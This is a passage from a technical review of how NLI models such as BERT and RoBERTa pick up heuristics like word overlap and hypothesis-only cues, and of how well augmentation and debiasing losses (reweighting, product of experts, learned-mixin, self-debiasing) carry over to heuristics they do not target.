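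A model that recovers quickly may have learned very little about meaning. To pass the negation set, it could learn to ignore the phrase "and false is not true" and still treat every other "not" as a sign of contradiction. Liu, Schwartz and Smith did not test the inoculated models on another challenge set, so their results don't show whether the benefit extended to other kinds of examples. They did find that ESIM could master a set of arithmetic problems after training on 100 examples, though its accuracy on MNLI fell as a result. Three simple rules that do no arithmetic, such as answering "neutral" if the hypothesis contains "more than" or "less than", label 82% of that set correctly.

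Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) added the missing check in *Diversify Your Datasets* by varying the test sentences. They trained BERT on sentence pairs that compare quantities with phrases such as "more than" and "less than", using only numbers from 30 to 49. Even after 20,000 examples, its accuracy stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299. BERT had apparently memorised many individual comparisons instead of learning to compare numbers.

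They also studied sentences with verbs like "lend". The premise "The allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land" contradicts the hypothesis "The allies have promised to lend Italy", in which Italy is what they lend. The hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and BERT trained on MNLI got 2% of such contradictions right. Further training on examples of this construction raised this to about 90%. The improvement carried over to verbs missing from those examples, but training on short, simple sentences worked less well for long, complex ones.

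Later work on inference from tables found a similar drawback. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports that training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved accuracy on such examples but lowered it on the original test sets.

Min and colleagues' result is more than inoculation in this narrow sense, because HANS differs from the edited MNLI sentences in vocabulary and in most of its constructions. But all of their HANS tests concern word overlap, which the added data targeted. They did not test whether inversion made BERT rely less on negation words or other cues in the hypothesis.

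### Training data written by language models

Language models can produce far more training data than a few editing rules, and in principle that data could counter many heuristics at once. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2, an early text generator, to write new pairs in the style of SNLI or MNLI. They then discarded pairs that would strengthen heuristics based on single words, two-word phrases, the length of the hypothesis, its length relative to the premise, word overlap, or the predictions of a model that sees only the hypothesis.

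To decide which features to filter, they measured how far each one departs from an even split among the three labels:

*z* = (*p* − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/*n*)

Here, *n* is the number of pairs with the feature, and *p* is the share of them that have a given label. For "nobody is", which appears only in contradictions in SNLI, *n* = 1,784 and *p* = 1, so *z* is about 60. If 34% of these pairs were contradictions, *z* would be about 0.6. The filter repeatedly finds the 20 features with the highest *z* for each label and rejects new pairs that combine one of those features with its label. It removed about 85% of the SNLI-style pairs that GPT-2 generated before the team adjusted the model's training to avoid these features, so GPT-2 had evidently learned the heuristics along with the task.

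BERT trained on the filtered MNLI and the new pairs scored 67.7% on HANS, compared with 54.4% for ordinary MNLI. It also improved from 75.9% to 79.2% on matched MNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. Both tests concern heuristics on the list. Wu and colleagues also used a broader collection of tests, but it does not isolate a heuristic outside the list. In one group of these tests, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.1% on pairs where one word replaces another. The two sentences in each pair otherwise share most of their words, so the filter for word overlap may have helped. Another group combines spelling errors, which the filter did not address, with word overlap, negation and length, and its pooled score barely changed, from 69.2% to 69.3%.

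*WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) tested one version of this data on more tasks by adding it to MNLI and training RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points on HANS and by 5.0 on a test of judging whether a sentence answers a question, but it fell by 2.1 on a set of varied linguistic problems. It changed by less than 1.5 points on the five other outside test sets. These results give no sign of a broad improvement, but they reveal little about any particular heuristic that the added data did not cover, because each test set mixes many difficulties.

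For the WANLI dataset, GPT-3 wrote new pairs modeled on MNLI pairs for which a model's confidence in the right label had fluctuated during training. Paid workers then checked and labeled the new pairs. This process did not target any named heuristic. RoBERTa-large scored 89.3% on HANS after training on WANLI's roughly 103,000 pairs alone, compared with 78.1% after training on MNLI. Training on both datasets together gave 82.0%.

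So a procedure can reduce errors from word overlap without specifically targeting it. But overlap was not necessarily a hidden heuristic in WANLI, because it may not have predicted the labels well there. Pairs on which a model's confidence fluctuates probably include many counterexamples to the heuristic, and similarity between premise and hypothesis is a weaker clue to the label in WANLI than in MNLI. WANLI also has its own cues, including words such as "second" and "was", which appear more often with some labels than others. The team did not test whether models trained on WANLI rely on these words.

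Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) built a larger collection that varied the subject matter instead. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, they used LLMs to write about 685,000 pairs in 38 domains, from recipes to legal documents. Models trained on these pairs were better than MNLI-trained ones at judging whether summaries, dialogue and other texts agree with their sources. The study did not report results for separate heuristics, and the LLM that wrote the hypotheses had learned to do so from MNLI, so it may have passed on some of MNLI's cues.

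The most recent of these studies, by Román Jaimes in December 2025, focuses on cues in the hypothesis. He first trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact model similar to BERT, on SNLI with and without the premises. It scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone, while guessing would score 33.3%. He argues that 61.6% is the proper baseline for judging whether a model reasons about both sentences. The hypothesis-only score shows how much the cues could contribute, but not how much the model relies on them when it also sees the premise.

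To find the cues, he scored two-word phrases by how often they occur with a label and how much they raise its probability. He used the logarithm of the frequency so that common but uninformative phrases such as "in the" would not dominate the ranking. An LLM then made small changes to the premises of pairs containing the top 20 phrases, so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. For example, a dog that "jumps to catch" a toy became one that "swims underwater" to catch it. Two LLM judges had to approve each change.

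People had made similar edits in earlier work. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding the edited examples had no advantage over adding a similar amount of ordinary data, and *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) found that editing one meaningful feature can stop a model from learning others.

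Román Jaimes trained the model on the edited pairs and their originals, mixed with an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs to limit the loss of accuracy on SNLI. He drew the ordinary pairs afresh on each pass through the data. The model labelled both the original pair and its edited version correctly 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. When the training left out the ordinary pairs, SNLI accuracy fell to 84.1%.

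His test pairs came from the same procedure as his training pairs and targeted the same kind of phrase, so the gain does not show that the model improved on heuristics the training did not cover. He did not use HANS or hold out any group of phrases for testing. The edits could even strengthen the word overlap heuristic, because he told the LLM to make entailing premises explicitly confirm the details in the hypothesis. In one example, the LLM added "tall" to a premise so that it would entail "A tall human standing".

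## Debiasing against a named heuristic and the effect on others

Researchers can change the training loss instead of adding counterexamples to the training data. The new loss gives more influence to the few counterexamples already in the data and less to the many examples that support the heuristic. This requires estimating how well the heuristic alone predicts the label of each training pair. The estimate usually comes from a bias-only model, which is deliberately weak and has access to little except the heuristic.

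### Building a bias-only model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built a bias-only model for word overlap in MNLI. They described each premise-hypothesis pair with five hand-chosen features. Three are whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all of its words appear in the premise, and the share of its words that do. The other two are the average and maximum distance between words in one sentence and their closest match in the other, measured with word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words).

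They then trained a linear classifier to predict the label from these features. It had to give neutral and contradiction equal probability, so it could only learn to separate entailment from the rest. They also gave entailed and non-entailed pairs equal total weight, so that the classifier would not just learn that one group is more common. They recorded its three label probabilities for every training pair, used these in the main model's loss, and tested the main model alone.

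The bias-only model for cues in the hypothesis is usually a classifier given only the hypothesis, so nobody has to list the cues in advance. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* tested this by adding a label to the start of each SNLI hypothesis, as in "contradiction and ...". The added label was correct at a chosen rate in training and random otherwise, and it was always random in testing. At a rate of 90%, ordinary models lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy, while models debiased with a hypothesis-only classifier lost at most about 5. When the added label was always correct in training, both kinds of model did no better than chance.

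Debiasing can target a cue that no researcher has identified, as long as the bias-only model can learn it. A test on a hidden heuristic therefore needs a cue that the bias-only model cannot learn.

### The losses

Let *p*ₖ be the main model's probability for label *k*, *b*ₖ the bias-only model's probability for the same label, and *y* the correct label. The ordinary cross-entropy loss on a pair is −ln *p*ᵧ. Example reweighting multiplies it by the probability that the bias-only model gives to the wrong labels:

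*L* = −(1 − *b*ᵧ) ln *p*ᵧ

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, raised this weight to a power, (1 − *b*ᵧ)^γ, usually with γ = 2, and called the result debiased focal loss. They trained the two models together instead of one after the other, and stopped the bias-only model's loss from changing any parameters the two shared.

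A product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1:

*q*ₖ = *p*ₖ*b*ₖ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*b*ⱼ, *L* = −ln *q*ᵧ

Clark and colleagues call this "bias product". Residual fitting, or DRiFt, the method in *Unlearn Dataset Bias*, uses the same loss. The justification is an assumption that the heuristic's features and the rest of the pair are independent once the label is known. Bayes' rule then gives

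P(label | whole pair) ∝ P(label | rest of the pair) × P(label | heuristic's features) / P(label)

If the three labels are equally common, the last term makes no difference. The bias-only model supplies the second factor, and the main model learns the first.

Suppose the bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the main model still gives each label 1/3. Multiplying the two models' probabilities and renormalizing gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The gradient of the loss with respect to the main model's logit (raw score) for the correct label is *q*ᵧ − 1, where *q*ᵧ is the combined probability of that label. If the correct label is entailment, the gradient is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, compared with 1/3 − 1 ≈ −0.67 for ordinary cross-entropy. If the correct label is neutral, the gradient is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95. The main model therefore learns little from an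 example that fits the heuristic and more than usual from a counterexample.

The two effects balance if the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate. If 90% of pairs with these features are entailments, the average gradient on the entailment logit is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so training does not push the main model to predict entailment from these features alone. With ordinary cross-entropy, the average gradient would be about −0.57, which pushes the model strongly towards the heuristic.

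Confidence regularization, which Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) introduced in *Mind the Trade-off*, changes the target that the main model has to match. The team first trained a teacher, an ordinary model with the same architecture as the main model, and recorded its probabilities *t*ₖ on the training pairs. They then softened these according to how well the bias-only model did on each pair:

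*s*ₖ = *t*ₖ^(1 − *b*ᵧ) / Σⱼ *t*ⱼ^(1 − *b*ᵧ), *L* = −Σₖ *s*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

The target is nearly uniform when *b*ᵧ is close to 1 and nearly the same as the teacher's original prediction when *b*ᵧ is close to 0. For example, if the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.98, the target for that label falls to 0.44 when *b*ᵧ = 0.9 but only to about 0.97 when *b*ᵧ = 0.05. The main model still learns from supporting examples, but it learns to be less confident about them.

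The table compares the losses on the same example. If 90% of pairs with the overlap features are entailments, a model that uses only those features minimises each loss by predicting the probability of entailment shown in the last column.

| Loss | Gradient size, label is entailment | Gradient size, label is neutral | Best probability of entailment from the heuristic alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 90% |
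| Example reweighting | 0.07 | 0.63 | 49% |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 9% |
| Product of experts | 0.10 | 0.95 | 33% |
| Confidence regularization (teacher at 0.98) | 0.11 | 0.64 | 40% |

In this example, reweighting weakens the heuristic without removing it, while the focal loss reverses it. The example is extreme for MNLI, where Utama and colleagues' overlap model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on only 12% of the training pairs. But the focal loss also had a larger side effect than a product of experts in practice. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on the entailed pairs in HANS, which varied by heuristic, was 96–100% without debiasing, 92–99% with a product of experts and 85–94% with the focal loss.

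Clark and colleagues showed another weakness of reweighting by planting a cue that usually ruled out one label but didn't indicate which of the other two was correct. The bias-only model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every pair, so the pairs received nearly equal weights. Accuracy with the cue randomised was 68.1% for ordinary training, 70.4% for reweighting and 77.3% for the product of experts. A model trained with the cue randomised scored 78.9%.

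### The learned-mixin

The product of experts can go wrong if the main model can detect when the heuristic is unreliable. Clark and colleagues created such a case by adding a token to each end of every MNLI hypothesis. In 80% of the training pairs, the last token was "0" and the first token matched the label 90% of the time. In the other 20%, the last token was "1" and the first was random. The bias-only model received only the first token, so it relied on that token equally in both groups.

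On pairs ending in "1", the main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's misplaced confidence. It gave the label indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give it about 33%, so debiasing had replaced the heuristic with its reverse on these pairs. The last token does not predict the label by itself, so this was not a test of a second heuristic. But the result shows that a cue missing from the bias-only model can change what the main model learns about the targeted cue.

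The learned-mixin addresses this problem by letting the main model decide how much to trust the bias-only model on each pair:

*q*ₖ ∝ *p*ₖ × *b*ₖ^*g*(*x*), with *g*(*x*) = ln(1 + e^(*w*·*h*))

*h* is the main model's last hidden layer for the pair *x*, and *w* is a learned weight vector. The formula keeps *g* positive, so the model cannot reverse the bias-only prediction. The loss is the ordinary product of experts when *g* = 1, and the bias-only model has no effect when *g* = 0. In the experiment with two tokens, *g* was about 0 where the first token was random and about 1.9 elsewhere. Accuracy with randomised tokens was 75.8%, up from 71.9% for the product of experts.

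The main model can also set *g* near 0 everywhere and learn the heuristic itself. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues penalized the entropy of the scaled bias-only prediction, which is highest when *g* is 0 and the prediction is uniform. They tuned the penalty's strength on the test set, so this version's results are probably somewhat inflated.

These methods improve accuracy on the heuristic they target. Clark and colleagues reported that BERT's HANS accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.2% with reweighting, 67.9% with a product of experts, 64.0% with the learned-mixin and 66.2% with the added penalty. Utama and colleagues raised it from 61.1% to 69.1% with confidence regularization, without lowering accuracy on MNLI. Training on the teacher's unsoftened predictions, which uses no information about word overlap, gave 64.4%, so some of the gain did not depend on targeting the heuristic. Utama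 and colleagues tested each debiased model only on the heuristic it targeted, so their results don't show the effect on other heuristics.

### Heuristics that the bias-only model misses

If the bias-only model gives every label of a pair a probability of 1/3, these probabilities cancel in the product of experts, so *q*ₖ = *p*ₖ and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Reweighting gives every such pair the same weight, 2/3, so none counts more than another in training. Confidence regularization softens the teacher's predictions on all such pairs by the same rule, and the main model can still copy the teacher's other heuristics from these predictions.

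On pairs for which the bias-only model's prediction is uniform, a heuristic that this model does not capture therefore helps the main model as much as it would without debiasing. For example, a bias-only model of word overlap does not detect negation, so on these pairs the main model still gains as much from treating "never" as a sign of contradiction.

The result changes if the missed heuristic occurs on pairs where the bias-only model is confident. In the earlier example, the bias-only model gave entailment a probability of 0.9. Suppose some of these pairs also contain a second cue, and 95% of those are entailments. Under ordinary training, their average initial gradient on the entailment logit would be about −0.62. With the product of experts it would be about −0.05, so debiasing against overlap also weakens the model's learning of the second cue.

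Debiasing instead strengthens the training signal for a cue that points to a different label. If the cue occurs in the same kind of pair but 70% of the pairs with it are contradictions, the average gradient on the contradiction logit grows in magnitude from −0.37 to −0.65. MNLI may well contain such a cue, since about half of its counterexamples to lexical overlap have a negation only in the premise. A loss that emphasises these counterexamples also pushes the model more strongly to treat a negation missing from the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction.

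### Debiasing one heuristic and testing another

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested for such side effects with two heuristics. They debiased BERT on MNLI using either a hypothesis-only model or a model of word overlap, then tested each version for both kinds of bias. The tests were HANS and a "hard" subset of the mismatched MNLI development set, which contains the pairs that a separate hypothesis-only classifier labelled incorrectly.

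| Bias countered | Loss | MNLI | Hard subset | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary cross-entropy | 84.5% | 77.6% | 61.9% |
| Hypothesis cues | Product of experts | 84.9% | 79.2% | 60.4% |
| Hypothesis cues | Debiased focal loss | 84.9% | 78.9% | 60.6% |
| Word overlap | Product of experts | 84.6% | 77.9% | 66.3% |
| Word overlap | Debiased focal loss | 84.3% | 77.7% | 69.3% |
| Both | Product of experts | 84.4% | 78.6% | 68.0% |
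| Both | Debiased focal loss | 84.5% | 78.4% | 69.1% |

The four rows that counter a single bias include real tests of a hidden heuristic. Hypothesis-only bias and overlap bias both help predict labels in MNLI, and a model that sees only the hypothesis cannot measure its overlap with the premise. The overlap model used comparisons between the two sentences and had no direct access to the hypothesis's words.

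Neither kind of debiasing clearly helped with the other bias. Countering hypothesis cues lowered HANS accuracy by 1.2 to 1.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 1.9 points across the baseline's four runs. Countering overlap raised accuracy on the hard subset by 0.1 to 0.4 points. Even methods that targeted hypothesis cues improved accuracy on the hard subset only slightly, so a weak benefit might not show up there. HANS is more sensitive, and its results differ clearly between methods that target overlap and methods that target something else.

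To counter both heuristics at once, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues either multiplied the main model's probabilities by those of both bias-only models or averaged the two bias-only predictions for the focal loss. The joint models kept most of the gains from debiasing against each heuristic separately. But because each heuristic had its own bias-only model, this only shows that the methods can counter two known heuristics together.

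*Unlearn Dataset Bias* reports a very different result for hypothesis-only debiasing. It compared three bias-only models for DRiFt: BERT given only the hypothesis, a model that added up the word vectors in each sentence, ignoring word order, and a model that used hand-chosen features, including shared words, negation and the difference in length. The table gives BERT's F1 scores on the non-entailed class in HANS. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the non-entailed pairs and rarely applies that label to entailed ones.

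| Bias-only model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Hypothesis only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Word vectors without order | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Hand-chosen features | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

The hypothesis-only row is another test of a hidden heuristic, and its gains look like strong transfer. On lexical overlap, the model in that row even did better than the one given direct information about shared words.

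Debiasing may not have caused most of this improvement. The team trained the debiased versions of BERT for eight passes through the data and the ordinary version for four. The ordinary version was also unusually weak. Its F1 of 7.8 on lexical overlap implies that it rejected only about 4% of the non-entailed pairs, while the 100 BERT runs that Min and colleagues used as their baseline averaged 28%. Results vary so much between runs that comparing against one weak baseline can greatly exaggerate a gain.

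Results for the two models without BERT's pretraining were more modest. With hypothesis-only debiasing, F1 on the three groups rose from 3–5 to 10–29 for ESIM and from below 1 to 2–8 for DA. All the changes were gains, so some transfer is possible, particularly if hypothesis cues and word overlap often favour entailment on the same pairs. But Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found no transfer to HANS when they averaged four runs, which makes large transfer to word overlap unlikely.

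*Unlearn Dataset Bias* also used the negation test, with the added phrase "false is not true". Debiasing against the hand-chosen features raised BERT's F1 for entailment only from 2.4 to 4.3, even though those features included negation. Debiasing against the hypothesis-only model raised it to 7.3, and against the word-vector model to 17.9. These numbers are hard to interpret because the strange added phrase may confuse a model in other ways. A classifier that used only the hand-chosen features had an F1 of 37.5 on the same entailed pairs, so the negation cue cannot explain all of BERT's errors.

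Another test replaces a word with its opposite, so the two sentences share most of their words but contradict each other. Each of the three kinds of debiasing raised BERT's F1 from 66.0 to between 75.3 and 76.0. Because the test contains only contradictions, the gain could come from handling word meanings better or just from predicting contradiction more often.

### Countering three heuristics

In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) extended this kind of comparison to three heuristics and seven difficult test sets. They debiased BERT on MNLI against word overlap, hypothesis cues or sentence length, using either reweighting or a product of experts. They took their overlap model from Clark and colleagues. For hypothesis cues, they trained RoBERTa on the hypothesis alone, which gave 60.4% accuracy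 on mismatched MNLI. The length model used only the two sentences' lengths, their mean and their difference, and scored 41.3%, about 6 points better than always guessing the most common label.

They also tried three ways to combine the methods. They multiplied the weights from all three bias-only models, multiplied all three sets of probabilities in one product of experts, or trained three separate reweighted models and combined their predictions. The table shows the test sets most closely related to the three heuristics.

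| Heuristic countered | Method | HANS | MNLI pairs that break hypothesis cues | Length test | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 63.8% | 73.9% | 82.2% | 83.5% |
| Word overlap | Reweighting | 69.2% | 70.6% | 82.3% | 84.2% |
| Word overlap | Product of experts | 71.0% | 70.1% | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| Hypothesis cues | Reweighting | 65.7% | 74.7% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Hypothesis cues | Product of experts | 63.8% | 73.0% | 81.1% | 83.3% |
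| Sentence length | Reweighting | 56.9% | 75.2% | 82.6% | 80.3% |
| Sentence length | Product of experts | 59.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 80.9% |
| All three | Multiplied weights | 54.6% | 71.7% | 82.6% | 84.0% |
| All three | Joint product of experts | 61.5% | 70.4% | 79.9% | 81.2% |
| All three | Three models combined | 72.5% | 73.9% | 83.1% | 84.5% |

The cue-breaking pairs again test a heuristic that debiasing against overlap did not target, and this time accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points. That test has only about 370 pairs, so the drop is 12 to 14 pairs. On a larger set of SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, the same debiasing lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Debiasing against hypothesis cues left HANS accuracy unchanged with the product of experts and raised it by 1.9 points with reweighting. Run-to-run variation could explain changes this small, since each score is the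 median of three runs.

Debiasing against length did much more damage, lowering HANS accuracy by 4 to 7 points. The length model has no information about shared words, so this procedure too had little information about overlap. Accuracy on MNLI also fell by about 3 points, which suggests that the method disrupted more than one heuristic. Debiasing barely improved accuracy on the length test, where ordinary BERT already did almost as well as on MNLI.

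Adding more bias-only models did not reliably help. With the multiplied weights, HANS accuracy was 54.6%, even though the combination targeted overlap. A pair has a low combined weight if any of the three heuristics predicts its label confidently, so the main model may lose useful training on many pairs for reasons unrelated to overlap. The joint product was also worse than ordinary training on all the tests in the table.

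Combining three separately debiased models worked best, with 72.5% on HANS, but one of the models targeted overlap, so the result is not evidence of transfer to a hidden heuristic. Some of the improvement may come from combining models rather than from debiasing. Comparing the result with a combination of three ordinary BERT models would help separate the two effects.

Liu and colleagues also tried changes to the data that targeted no particular heuristic. They doubled MNLI by translating each hypothesis into German and back to create a paraphrase. BERT's accuracy rose by 2.7 points on HANS and by 0.7 points on the pairs that break hypothesis cues. Paraphrasing changes the words in the hypothesis, which can weaken both heuristics, so it is less specific than a bias-only model. However, the gain on HANS was smaller than with a method that targeted overlap.

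### Transfer to other entailment datasets

Another way to look for unintended benefits is to test a debiased model on NLI datasets that researchers built differently. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) did this in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*. They wanted a training objective that a model could not satisfy with the hypothesis alone, so they considered predicting the premise *P* from the hypothesis *H* and the label *y*:

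ln P(*P* | *H*, *y*) = ln P(*y* | *P*, *H*) − ln P(*y* | *H*) + ln P(*P* | *H*)

They treated the last term as constant. The first term is the usual NLI objective, and the second penalises a model if the hypothesis alone reveals the label. Their first method estimates the second term with a classifier that learns to predict the label from the main model's representation of the hypothesis, while a reversed gradient changes the representation to make this harder. Their second method replaces some premises with random ones and trains the model not to recover the original label from those pairs.

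Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI and tested it on 12 other test sets. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI did worse than always guessing the most common label on all but the two MNLI sets, whose cues resemble SNLI's. Most of the 12 sets therefore had no hypothesis cues or had different ones from SNLI. SNLI's hard subset, also one of the 12, may still contain some of the original cues.

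The first method improved accuracy on 9 of the 12 sets. Eight of those gains were below 2 points, and the other was 6.5. But accuracy fell by 1.8 points on the hard subset of SNLI, the test most directly related to the targeted cues. The second method improved accuracy on only five sets, but by larger amounts, including 31 points on SICK, a set of sentence pairs about everyday scenes. The ordinary model had scored 25.6% there, below chance for three labels, so a change in how often the model chose each label could explain much of the gain.

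The target datasets were not completely unseen, because Belinkov and colleagues used each one's development set to tune the debiased models. They tried six values for each of two settings and kept the best of the 36 combinations for each target. This gives the debiased models an advantage over a single ordinary model, and that selection alone could produce small gains.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues ran a similar test with BERT trained on SNLI. Two debiasing methods, product of experts and focal loss, each improved accuracy on all ten datasets other than MNLI, by 0.2 to 3.8 points, but not on MNLI. This fits the explanation that the methods help when SNLI's hypothesis cues no longer work. But the team again chose the debiasing strength separately for each target dataset. The gains also still reflect the targeted heuristic, because a model can improve on a new dataset just by relying less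 on the cues it learned from SNLI.

In *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) compared five debiasing methods that target hypothesis cues. They applied all five to the same model, a small recurrent network trained on SNLI. They chose settings on development data pooled from 14 other NLI datasets and reported the average accuracy on those datasets' test sets.

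| Training method | SNLI | Average of 14 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6% | 49.4% |
| Belinkov and colleagues' first method | 78.4% | 50.5% |
| DRiFt (product of experts) | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| Learned-mixin | 56.4% | 51.1% |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| A form of example reweighting | 75.4% | 49.9% |

The best method gained 3.3 points on the other datasets and lost 8.3 on SNLI. Its score of 52.7% was slightly below the 53.2% that Zhang and colleagues got from a random forest, a much simpler classifier, with 19 hand-chosen features. Always guessing each dataset's most common label gave 47.1%. BERT without debiasing scored 62.2%, so using a pretrained model helped far more than any of the five methods. An average over 14 datasets cannot show which heuristics a model uses, because the datasets differ in vocabulary, subject matter and labelling rules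 as well as in their cues.

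## Debiasing without naming the heuristic: tests at both ends of word overlap

For all the bias-only models described so far, a researcher had to choose the input, such as shared words, the hypothesis alone or sentence length. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) removed this choice for natural language understanding (NLU) models with a method called self-debiasing. Its bias-only model is a copy of the main model, trained on so little data that it mostly learns heuristics. In principle, this could counter heuristics that nobody has noticed. A good score on HANS alone would not show that it does, because HANS tests only one family of heuristics.

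### A bias-only model that finds its own heuristics

Self-debiasing assumes that a model learns heuristics before the rest of the task. To check this, Utama and colleagues planted a heuristic in MNLI. They put a number code for a label at the start of 30% of the hypotheses, with 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. They made four versions of the data, in which the code was correct for 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of these hypotheses. During training, they tested BERT on one set of pairs with only correct codes and another with only wrong ones.

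Early in training, BERT scored about 100% when the codes were correct and nearly 0% when they were wrong. The effect was clearer when the codes were more reliable. But a label code is about as simple as a cue can be, so the experiment shows only that BERT learns a very easy heuristic first. A briefly trained model may not pick up a heuristic that takes longer to learn, and self-debiasing would then not correct for it.

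Stopping BERT early did not produce a useful bias-only model because its predictions were too uncertain. Most of its chosen labels had a probability of only about 0.4, so training pairs would have received nearly equal weights. Several passes through a smaller sample made the model more confident. For MNLI, the team used three passes over 2,000 pairs. They chose these settings using only training data, not HANS, so that the model labelled 60–70% of the other training pairs correctly and was more than 90% confident in most of its answers.

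The briefly trained model then labels the rest of the training set. Its probabilities go into the same losses as before (example reweighting, a product of experts or confidence regularization), so a pair has less influence on training if this model labels it correctly and confidently.

Utama and colleagues trained ten such models on different samples to see which heuristics they pick up. They split the MNLI development set by whether a simple word-overlap model labelled each pair correctly, then split it again by whether a hypothesis-only model did. The ten models scored 79–85% on the pairs that the overlap model got right and 56–59% on the others. On the hypothesis-only split, they scored 72–77% and 48–50%. Utama and colleagues also saw one model fail to train and guess at random. The models had apparently picked up both kinds of cue without any instruction.

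They had also learned something else, since even on the harder pairs they scored well above the 33% expected from guessing. Some of their confident correct answers probably come from the core relation, and self-debiasing gives those pairs less weight too.

### Annealing and the results on HANS

Down-weighting so many pairs wastes training data and lowers accuracy on MNLI. To limit this, Utama and colleagues gradually made the bias-only model's predictions less extreme, a step they call annealing. At training step *t* of *T*, they replaced its probability *b*ₖ for label *k* with

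*b*ₖ^α / Σⱼ *b*ⱼ^α, where α = 1 − (1 − *a*)*t*/*T*

The exponent α falls from 1 to *a*, which they set to 0.8. Suppose the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the other two labels 0.005 each. By the end of training, the 0.99 has become 0.97, so example reweighting now gives the pair a weight of about 0.03 instead of 0.01. With *a* = 0, the final probabilities would be uniform and the loss would be equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy.

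The table compares HANS accuracy with that of earlier models debiased specifically against word overlap. Ordinary BERT scored 61.5%.

| Loss | Overlap named in advance | Self-debiasing | Self-debiasing with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example reweighting | 69.2% | 68.6% | 69.7% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 68.5% | 66.8% |
| Confidence regularization | 69.1% | 67.7% | 67.1% |

Self-debiasing did about as well as debiasing that names the heuristic, but it lowered accuracy on MNLI more. Ordinary BERT scored 84.5% on MNLI. Without annealing, self-debiased BERT scored 81.4% with reweighting, 80.7% with a product of experts and 83.9% with confidence regularization. Annealing raised the product-of-experts score by 1.2 points.

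The bias-only model had learned word overlap by itself, so the HANS results don't show what happens to a heuristic that it misses.

The annealing experiments also showed that the main model can return to a heuristic late in training. Utama and colleagues varied *a* on a related task, deciding whether two questions are paraphrases. Models trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) tend to treat questions with the same words as paraphrases, and the PAWS test set contains many pairs that share the same words but are not paraphrases. As *a* approached 0, accuracy on PAWS fell back to that of ordinary BERT.

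*Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (Honda, Oka and colleagues, 2024) reran the version with annealing and confidence regularization and found a similar gain on HANS but not on PAWS. It scored 63.7% on HANS, compared with 55.2% for their ordinary BERT, and 31.0% on PAWS, below BERT's 36.7%. Honda and colleagues chose *a* again, using ordinary development data, because, by their account, Utama and colleagues had tuned it on the challenge sets. Utama and colleagues, however, describe using one value for all three of their tasks and no information from those sets.

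Utama and colleagues also tested confidence regularization on four other entailment datasets, without adjusting any settings for them. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to ordinary BERT.

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Overlap named in advance | Self-debiasing without annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK (everyday scenes) | 55.2% | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| RTE (an early entailment benchmark) | 63.6% | −0.5 | +0.5 |
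| GLUE diagnostic (varied linguistic problems) | 58.6% | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| SciTail (science questions) | 65.4% | +1.4 | +0.4 |

Self-debiasing improved accuracy on all four datasets, by an average of 1.1 points, compared with 0.4 when the team named word overlap as the heuristic. The comparison is fairer than it would be if the team had chosen new settings for each dataset, but most of the changes are small, and none of the datasets isolates a particular heuristic.

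### The reverse heuristic

In every HANS pair, the premise contains all of the hypothesis's words. *Looking at the Overlooked* examined the whole range of overlap. The team trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, tested them on SNLI, and grouped the SNLI pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise.

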